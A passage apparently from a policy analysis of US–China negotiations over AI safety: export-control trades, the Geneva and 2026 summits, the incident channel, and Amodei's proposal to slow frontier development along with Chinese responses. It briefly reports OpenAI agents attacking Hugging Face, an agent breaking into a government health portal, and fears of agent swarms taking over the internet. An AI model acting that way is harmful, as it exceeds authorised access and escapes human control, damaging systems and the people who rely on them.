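| Removal from the entity list and similar lists | The most frequent request in Shanghai | Huawei no longer expects it |
| Market access | Chinese AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad | Tariffs have become a smaller grievance |
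| **China holds** | | |
| Rare earths | Exports are still far below their earlier level | Beijing suspended its newest controls in the 2025 trade truce |
| Open-weight releases (models anyone may download) | Xi puts openness at the centre of AI policy | Officials have considered restricting the best models |
| Transparency | Chinese experts reject inspection on American terms | They propose exchanging test methods and incident reports |
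| Training pace | No public offer to limit it | Beijing has accepted slower progress to protect its chip industry |

Most of the evidence about Shanghai comes from Graylin and colleagues, who report Graylin's conversations there with people he doesn't name. He ranked their requests by how often and how strongly they made them. The ranking is useful, but it isn't based on a survey, and companies with something to gain were well represented at the conference.

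### Chips for safety

American specialists disagree about a trade they call "chips for safety". Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as easing export controls on advanced AI chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should reject the trade, as it did in 2024. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider it. Domino Theory quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" and arguing that they did not prevent China from creating powerful AI.

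The trade only makes sense if Beijing wants the chips. In August 2025 it wanted something similar. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechCentral. This memory helps AI processors handle large amounts of data quickly, and the controls were making it harder for Huawei to develop its own AI chips. But the officials wanted this as part of a trade deal, and the report mentioned no offer on AI safety.

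Washington offered finished chips instead. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a processor one generation behind the company's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's sales to American customers, buyers had to follow screening procedures, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States, where they would also incur a 25 percent tariff in transit. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

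Beijing kept Nvidia's H200 chips out at first, and Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) attributes this partly to the history of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20. Washington had allowed sales of the H20, banned them in April 2025, and allowed them again in July. Chinese officials then told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns. Beijing seems to have concluded that if Chinese companies learned to build good models with the H200, Washington would cut off access to it too.

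Researchers in China also objected to the terms. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that testing in the United States raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that accepting the revenue-sharing could look like recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. Trump had said that China's desire to develop its own chips was why it wasn't buying. The Fudan researchers don't deny that desire, but they think Trump ignored the effect of his own conditions.

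Beijing does want some of the chips, though. In July officials told some companies they could buy limited numbers for training models, as long as they gave priority to Chinese chips for running them. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. A server with eight of the chips was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company's interim chief executive gave no reason, so the halt isn't evidence of what Beijing wanted.

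Chinese companies value American chips much more than their government does. A price three times last year's shows what a company would pay to train a better model, but in deciding what to give up for chips in a treaty, Xi also has to consider Huawei's sales and the chance that the next American president cancels the licences. In the worked example, chips that would be worth 6 to China if the supply were secure are worth only 3 if Beijing sees an even chance that Washington will cut them off before they are useful. The offer would then fall short of the 3.55 that China needs. Washington could probably improve it more by making the supply harder to withdraw than by adding more chips.

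Beijing may also have exaggerated its reluctance to get better terms, a kind of concealment that Fearon's account predicts. But leaving 600,000 chips in Hong Kong while Chinese companies are short of computing power is a large sacrifice to make for a bluff, so it is better evidence of real reluctance than a speech about self-reliance would be.

Renting American chips in data centres abroad made this easier, but on November 16 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop the practice. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. If Beijing now releases the chips in Hong Kong, that will suggest its restraint depended on being able to rent chips abroad, and that the US could get more for chips in a negotiation than it seemed in the spring. If Beijing still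 holds them back, trading chips for safety will look like a poor deal from China's side as well as from Singer's.

### Pressure as a substitute for payment

Chris McGuire, who wants any safety dialogue to go with tighter export controls, would make the lack of a deal worse for China instead of offering a side payment. In the worked example, this could succeed if a deal would lift the tighter controls. If those controls take 4 from the benefit China expects without a deal, China would sign at a 2 percent risk with no side payment. But if the controls would stay after a deal, they take 4 from both outcomes, and China signs only when it puts the risk above about 7.1 percent, which is slightly worse for Washington than without the tighter controls.

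So pressure helps in this example only if the United States is prepared to relieve it, which is close to what Mallaby suggests. McGuire could reply that a larger American lead would frighten Beijing, which would raise p. That is possible, but Paul Triolo expects the hostility from tighter controls to make technical talks on safety harder. If he is right, the two sides might never discuss some deals that both would accept.

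### Delisting

The most frequent request Graylin heard in Shanghai was for the United States to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists. His contacts described this as a small concession for Washington that would be highly symbolic for Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent are already lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. Access to TSMC came next among the technology requests, because his contacts thought it more achievable than access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. They didn't ask for Huawei's removal, and the company has accepted its listing as permanent.

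Like the 2025 request for memory chips, this list of requests suggests that Beijing is not desperate for Nvidia's products and most wants help becoming independent of American chips. TSMC could manufacture chips that Chinese companies had designed, and high-bandwidth memory would help Huawei finish its own. Washington is least likely to provide this kind of help. Removing a few less sensitive companies from the lists might be easier. Graylin suggests a conditional trial, which Washington could reverse if it went badly.

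His contacts suggested things China might give in return, but none would slow AI down. China could push its firms to compete less aggressively in foreign markets, and it could invest jointly with the United States, both there and in developing countries. Several contacts also supported an international standard for safety evaluation, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear power. Delisting might therefore lead to an agreement on testing, but there is no evidence that it would lead to a cap on training.

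Some of the Chinese developers also argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would supply more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners on testing. The argument has some merit, since thorough tests of a large model use a lot of computing power. But a laboratory can use the same chips to train its next model, and the developers would obviously benefit from having more of them. A proposal to let Chinese companies rent chips abroad only for testing would be more convincing, if anyone could make sure that they used them for nothing else.

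### Keeping chips out of the AI talks

Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, advises against issue linkage, which makes agreement on one matter depend on a concession in another, as in a trade of chips for safety. In May 2026 he said that leaving difficult issues such as chip exports to separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere" for talks on AI. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposes starting with work on assessing technical risks, on ethics and on AI's effects on employment, because openness about nuclear and other strategic weapons will be hard to achieve in the near term.

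Sun's advice to separate the issues would avoid a repeat of Geneva in 2024, where the Chinese side objected to chip controls, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. But it would also remove the side payment. Talks on AI alone can produce only what both governments already want, such as a hotline or a shared vocabulary for accidents. In the worked example, China would never sign the deal in those talks if it put the risk at 2 percent. Sun's approach seems sensible for the early meetings but insufficient for any agreement that slows AI down.

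The Fudan researchers take nearly the opposite view from Sun, calling chips the most consequential and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Neither they nor Sun can decide the matter, but the two governments have so far held their AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, which at least keeps linkage possible. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

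### Advantages China already holds

A deal to slow AI down might require China to give up something it has, which is harder than promising not to seek something new. Rare earths are the best evidence that it sometimes will. Under the November 2025 truce, Beijing directly traded leverage for relief from American technology controls. It suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that had extended the entity list to subsidiaries of listed companies. But Beijing had announced the suspended controls only a few weeks earlier and kept older ones, so it gave up a new threat more than an established advantage. A year later, after three summits, rare-earth exports were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

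China's market for payment cards is a less encouraging case. Brookings recounts how Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, grew. After losing a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, China agreed to open the market within a reasonable period of time. Mastercard received a licence in 2020 and processed its first domestic payment in 2024, while Visa was still waiting in mid-2026. By the time China opened the market, UnionPay no longer needed protection. If Beijing treated AI the same way, it might accept limits that took effect only once it had caught up.

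Limits on open-weight models might be easier to trade, because Beijing already has doubts about such models. The restrictions it has discussed with technology companies would cover foreign access to the most capable models, including some that haven't been released, although Graylin thinks the government may be divided or the plans narrower than they sound. If Beijing intends to restrict its best models anyway, Washington would be foolish to offer concessions in return. Otherwise, Beijing could demand large concessions, because Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on foreign customers and open models help attract them.

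Chinese experts are fairly open to transparency, as long as it is mutual. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggests that the two countries exchange incident reports, methods for testing models and techniques for detecting deepfakes. But she says China would not accept being "folded passively into" compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao would add a regular technical working group and talks about what testing a model should undergo before release. These proposals would require little from Chinese companies beyond time and some openness about failures, and none of them would let foreign inspectors into a laboratory.

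Cai, Sun and Xiao all made detailed proposals between May and early September 2026, but none included a limit on how fast either country trains its models. Xiao considers a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. Scholars may avoid the subject of a training limit because the leadership hasn't raised it, so their silence doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse one.

The H200 case is the closest thing to evidence that China would slow AI training for something it valued more, in this case its own chip industry. But China set the terms itself and could change its mind at any time. Under a treaty, it would have neither freedom, and it would be slowing down for safety, which it has not yet shown it values as much as its chipmakers. As of early September, Xiao noted, Beijing had not publicly said what it wanted from the AI dialogue.

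## What China has agreed to and refused in AI talks since 2023

Beijing has not published its terms for an AI deal, but Chinese leaders and officials have been discussing AI with Americans since late 2023. The proposals they have accepted and passed over are better evidence of their terms than speeches are. The record is short, though, and much of the detail comes from Americans. The reliance on American accounts matters most for the Geneva talks of 2024, which are Chris McGuire's main evidence that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get American technology.

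### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2023 at Woodside, California, for what the Los Angeles Times describes as the first high-level discussion between the two countries of the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel, and the leaders authorised talks between officials for the following year. If that account is right, such a channel had support at the top of the Chinese government almost three years before the two countries agreed to create one.

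American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Americans wanted to talk about the misuse of AI, including by China, and about AI that escapes human control. The Chinese criticised American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no agreement, and the two governments didn't hold another official dialogue on AI until September 2026.

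Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation had dismissed runaway AI as academic. The newspaper does not give their names or nationalities, and the two former officials it names are American. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, people on the American side complained privately that Beijing had sent too many diplomats and too few specialists.

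Soon after the meeting, the Chinese Foreign Ministry reported that the Chinese side had objected sternly to American restrictions, that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and that both sides saw risks and opportunities in the technology. This confirms the Western account that the Chinese delegation raised the restrictions. The claim that the delegates dismissed runaway AI is less certain because it depends on unnamed participants, but it is plausible, and a diplomatic summary would probably have left the dismissal out. It is also unclear from the participants' account whether the delegates thought the danger unreal, knew too little about it or had instructions to discuss something else.

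Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in several unofficial talks, reports that Chinese experts often ask why the United States should lead a conversation about AI safety when it has no federal AI law and China has rules enforced by several agencies. Others argue that if Washington were really worried about frontier AI, it would restrain its own companies first. American participants reply that California has a law on frontier AI and that existing consumer protection rules apply. The Chinese objections are about America's right to set the agenda, and someone who believes runaway AI is a real danger could still make them. So a cold reception in Geneva is weak evidence of what the delegates believed about the technology.

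After Geneva, the United States also did not invite China to a meeting of national AI safety institutes that it organised in San Francisco later in 2024.

### The suspicion of a trap

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally" view any American attempt to limit a capability "as being a trap". Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers believe the United States proposes guardrails when its lead in a technology is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. That belief would explain the suspicion, since it implies that an American offer to discuss limits is a sign that China is catching up and would be foolish to stop.

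Some Americans suspect a trap too. The Los Angeles Times describes a fear that Beijing will win concessions by arguing that it is behind. People in Washington who share this fear cite China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's negotiations over hacking, which they believe ended in agreements that hurt American companies.

Before the Washington summit in 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Trump wanted to talk about AI because he feared China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent had claimed in May that the Chinese wanted to talk because they were behind. Each government could tell its public that the other was talking out of weakness, which probably made the meetings easier to hold. These claims would make a limit on training harder to agree on, because each side would suspect that the other needed the limit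 more.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima, Peru, six months after the Geneva talks. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their published accounts. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

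The leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement. An army could use AI to interpret radar signals, or to advise a commander on whether an attack was under way, and still leave the decision to a person. Neither government offered the other a way to check whether it was keeping to the agreement.

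The agreement is still some evidence against the strongest version of Sullivan's remark, because Beijing accepted a restriction the Americans wanted on a military use of AI. The restriction applied equally to both countries and did not affect the gap between their AI industries, so China had little reason to fear a trap.

Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but found that they "didn't seem particularly interested". For most of the next year and a half, the two governments argued about chips instead.

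### Beijing, May 2026

Alarm over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model revived official interest in talks. On April 24 a US Treasury official announced that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. Shortly before the trip, a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take. Chinese officials were more guarded. On May 7 a Foreign Ministry spokesman, asked who would lead the talks for China, said he had no information.

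Trump met Xi during a visit from May 13 to 15. They agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They discussed AI only lightly, and neither government explicitly mentioned technology issues in its summary of the meeting, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted. The main result for AI was a planned dialogue between the two governments, which China's Foreign Ministry confirmed afterwards.

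Ten days later, Fudan University (2026) assessed the meeting more favourably, crediting it with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries. That seems fair, because the dialogue did take place four months later.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the new dialogue just before Xi's state visit, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. He Lifeng, who also runs China's trade talks with the United States, is much more senior than the diplomat who led China's delegation in Geneva. The Foreign Ministry seems to have less control over the AI dialogue than it had in 2024. Wall Street News reported that when a reporter asked about the date of the next round in October, the ministry's spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge.

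Bessent focused on creating the incident channel. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese summary quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). On September 26 both governments announced the channel and a continuing dialogue. They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

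The US and Chinese governments differed on whether they had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The White House announced that both sides would use the term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used only "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry then said that it "respects the US side's wording" and that countries could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", according to Mint. This reads like a polite refusal, since the ministry would have little need to seek consensus on a term it had already accepted.

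The name could matter later because people who want to halt superintelligence mean systems that don't exist yet. If an agreement used "superintelligence" for all AI, its drafters would need another term for the systems they wanted to stop, and the two governments could easily sign the same sentence with different systems in mind.

Berkowitz pointed out a larger gap in the incident channel: it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the governments would tell each other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call.

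Among the specialists who spoke to VOA, Paul Triolo thinks one likely reason for a warning is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country, as Australia said an OpenAI agent had done to a government health portal. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks.

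Triolo also argues that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on when to share those reports. Requiring Chinese laboratories to report their failures promptly, even though Washington might hear of them, would be a much bigger concession than setting up a phone line. Neither government has announced such a requirement as part of the deal.

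### Shenzhen, November 2026

Three days before Trump and Xi met again, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Yicai, a Chinese financial outlet, reported that spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "closed and exclusive" circles in AI. She didn't threaten the summit, which went ahead despite a new American rule on chips.

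Xi and Trump met for about an hour on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent gave a much more specific account on American television the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

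The table compares what each government reported about the Washington and Shenzhen meetings.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | Says "AI"; respects the American wording |
| Dialogue | Risks and benefits, next meeting by November | Risks and benefits, next round in November |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control | People involved in military decisions | AI always under human control, with no mention of military decisions |
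| Model testing | Bessent expected an exchange of methods | Not in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen |

Bessent's claim would be the most important result of the three Trump–Xi meetings if Beijing confirmed it. VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule would work in practice. Bessent was also imprecise about what the leaders had agreed, referring in the same interview to "any" military decision and to "major" operations. A rule with the first scope would cover a drone choosing a target, but one limited to major operations might not.

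Xi's own phrase is inconclusive because China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023, already called for AI to remain under human control at all times. He may have repeated that line in Shenzhen, and Bessent may have understood it as a military promise. Or Xi may have said more in private than Beijing wanted to publish. The military agreement deserves much less confidence than the 2024 nuclear statement until China puts it in writing, as both governments did with the nuclear statement.

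On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) objected that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic, because China's arsenal is far smaller than those of the other two countries. Beijing could make the same objection to a cap on AI training as long as it has fewer chips.

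Trump was not interested in limits either. Back in Washington, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins." Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed November 27 for the next round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi also plan to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

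### Declarations and the United Nations

Some Chinese analysts worry that a framework with Washington alone would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries, according to Geopolitechs. This concern helps explain why Beijing puts so much effort into larger forums, though it didn't prevent the bilateral dialogue.

At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, China joined the United States and 26 other countries in a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to study the risks and cooperate, but accepted no restrictions. At the follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, ministers agreed to work towards setting thresholds beyond which the risks from a model would be severe. China attended but didn't sign. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which had much less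 about catastrophic risk. The United States and Britain declined to sign it.

China's record on military AI is similarly mixed. It signed a general call for responsible military use at The Hague in February 2023, but endorsed neither the American declaration on the subject that year nor a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024. When governments met again in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the closing declaration. If the two leaders did agree in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions, they went further than either country did in Spain.

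At the United Nations, China has focused on access to AI. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capabilities. The United States co-sponsored it, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI a few months earlier. Both resolutions are non-binding and passed without a vote. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is likely to be based in the city. At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world.

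Beijing therefore doesn't avoid international commitments on AI, and its proposed organisation in Shanghai would cost it money. But that organisation and China's UN resolution are mainly about sharing AI more widely, which would help Chinese companies find customers.

### What the record has in common

Nothing both governments have accepted so far limits the models either may train. They have agreed to statements of principle, a dialogue and an incident channel. The nuclear statement restricts how an army may use AI but not how capable the AI can be. The public record does not show either government asking the other to limit training, so it does not support the claim that China has refused such a limit. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS saw "almost no support" among American policymakers even for formal talks with China on governing AI.

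China probably came closest to refusing a limit on capability in Seoul in May 2024, when it declined to join the work on risk thresholds. It may have disliked that the forum was run by Western governments and their allies. But it had signed at Bletchley, a forum of the same kind, so the content of the Seoul statement may have mattered too.

McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both may well be right, but they are predicting how the two governments would respond to a proposal that neither government has made. Sisson is a little more hopeful that a modest agreement could lead to a larger one.

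China's record has at least two possible explanations. Beijing may agree only to restrictions that require it to give up little, or it may accept restrictions that bind both countries equally and don't affect which of them is ahead. The nuclear statement is consistent with both explanations. A written rule that humans must take part in all military decisions would help show which is right, because it would bind both armies equally but require the People's Liberation Army to give up some of the speed it wants from AI. If Xi signed such a rule in Miami, the first explanation would be hard to maintain.

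## The September 2026 slowdown proposal and the Chinese replies

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the AI industry slow down. China's Foreign Ministry and state media replied within days, and several Chinese scientists added their views in December. Neither Amodei nor most of the people who answered him can negotiate for their governments. But neither the United States nor China has publicly asked the other to limit training, so this exchange is the best available evidence of how people in China respond to the idea.

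### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, he writes that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had convinced him that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

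He proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He doesn't want companies to stop training models.

The essay also argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", because those projects would take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises this passage in *The Race to What?*.

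Amodei therefore wants to restrict China further while the United States slows down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures: controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and renting chips in data centres abroad, better protection against model theft, and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation. He expects that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits with China later.

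These restrictions are essential to the plan. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research, but the American lead is probably shorter than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models, buy older training data cheaply or benefit in other ways from following closely behind. On these figures, a year's slowdown would exceed the present lead, but stopping distillation could make up much of the difference.

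People in Beijing have an obvious reason to dislike the proposal, because the time American companies gained for safety would come partly from measures that set Chinese companies back.

Amodei may also be asking for more restrictions than his plan needs. Like the AI Futures Project, ChinaTalk expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese companies too, which would preserve some of the American lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one and considers it more important than a lead of a few months.

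Chinese readers were right to conclude that Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead. He writes that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and in an earlier strategy paper Anthropic recommended a lead of 12 to 24 months. Read literally, however, his rule would let the United States use up its whole lead, and China would benefit from the two countries being level.

His plan for global coordination has four levels: a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons, mandatory testing of powerful models before release, a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause. He thinks a full pause is unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check.

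### Whether the proposal took account of Chinese terms

Beijing had published no official terms, but around the start of September a post from the state broadcaster CCTV set out two principles for AI talks with the United States. The Center for American Progress reports that observers widely took them as Chinese conditions. The first was to distinguish real security threats from technological competition. The second was that Washington should prove its rules applied equally to American companies before asking China to restrict its models. The post named Anthropic as a company that the United States should investigate first and subject to outside audits.

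Amodei's proposal meets much of the second principle. Permanent evaluators inside Anthropic would probably see more than ordinary auditors do, and the company committed to them without waiting for anyone else, including China. Nothing indicates that he was responding to CCTV, but an American negotiator could still cite the commitment.

The proposal does much worse on the first principle, because it treats safety and competition as parts of one plan. Amodei might reply that they can't be separated. If Chinese companies overtook American ones during a slowdown, the most capable models would come from developers who hadn't slowed down, and the world might be no safer. That concern is reasonable, but it explains only why the United States should avoid falling behind, and he also recommends widening the lead.

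The timing is also awkward, because Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm within a year, but the larger American lead that he thinks would help with negotiations would take three to five years to build. He partly allows for this by saying that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that a ban on help with biological weapons could come first. But he still asks for the restrictions now and leaves the agreements that would slow China down for later.

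*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, argues that the essay has the wrong priorities. It says the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The column draws on a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leading country pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the two countries escape that outcome in the model if the country behind becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't help.

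This is a little unfair to Amodei, who wants the leader to slow down only as far as its lead allows, not to pause and risk being overtaken. But the point about fear agrees with the earlier worked example, in which China would sign without a payment only if it put the chance of disaster above about 7 percent. Evidence about accidents might raise China's estimate. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks that honestly showing China what Americans are observing would be "a huge way to influence" it. The Center for American Progress proposed starting the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack.

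### The employees' letter

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter that AI company employees published on July 28. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The employees didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their central request, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was for the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, according to Willison (2026).

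The letter's request would be easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's plan. The effort would be international from the start and wouldn't depend on one country staying ahead, whereas Amodei puts global coordination third. Tools for checking how a company trains its models would be useful to both governments, whichever was ahead. But the letter is easier to accept partly because the request is so small. The letter didn't define how pacing would work, so China had no terms to accept or refuse.

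Anthropic endorsed the letter in July, but Willison notes that it had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" the same month. The company therefore already held both parts of the position that Amodei set out in September. In July it could support an international effort without explaining what China would gain, but his essay made that omission much harder to overlook.

The Chinese criticism doesn't seem to have changed Amodei's terms. On November 30 he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with proposals for American legislation. In it he restates the third step as international coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the incident channel agreed at the Washington summit. He also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI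 first.

### The replies in September

Only the Foreign Ministry clearly replied on behalf of the state. On September 14 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests, according to The Straits Times. He called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. He did not say that China would refuse to slow down, or name any conditions under which it might agree.

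In an editorial the same day, China Daily, a state-owned newspaper aimed largely at foreigners, called the proposals by Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added, "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." But it said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and that the coming dialogue was an opportunity to do so.

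The complaint about exclusion is partly right. Amodei includes China in his third step, but companies in democratic countries would have begun setting standards and speed limits in the second. China could then join discussions about rules it hadn't helped to write.

Global Times, a nationalist Communist Party-owned tabloid, interviewed several experts. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, gave the clearest objection, saying that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" or hold back other countries' development (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

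Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, doubted that anyone meant to slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he told Global Times. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, who works at a research academy for international trade, accused Americans of assuming that other countries would treat them as they would treat others. This complaint about mirror imaging has some truth in it. Amodei wants his own country to have a commanding lead, which makes it easier to understand why he fears that China would use a lead to dominate other countries.

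The newspaper's experts saw both Amodei's "slow down" and the "no moratorium" of the American politicians who opposed him as ways of keeping China behind. This suggests they objected to more than the idea of slowing down, since the politicians opposed that too. However, their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think generally, because a state newspaper chose whom to interview and can find a bad motive in almost any American policy.

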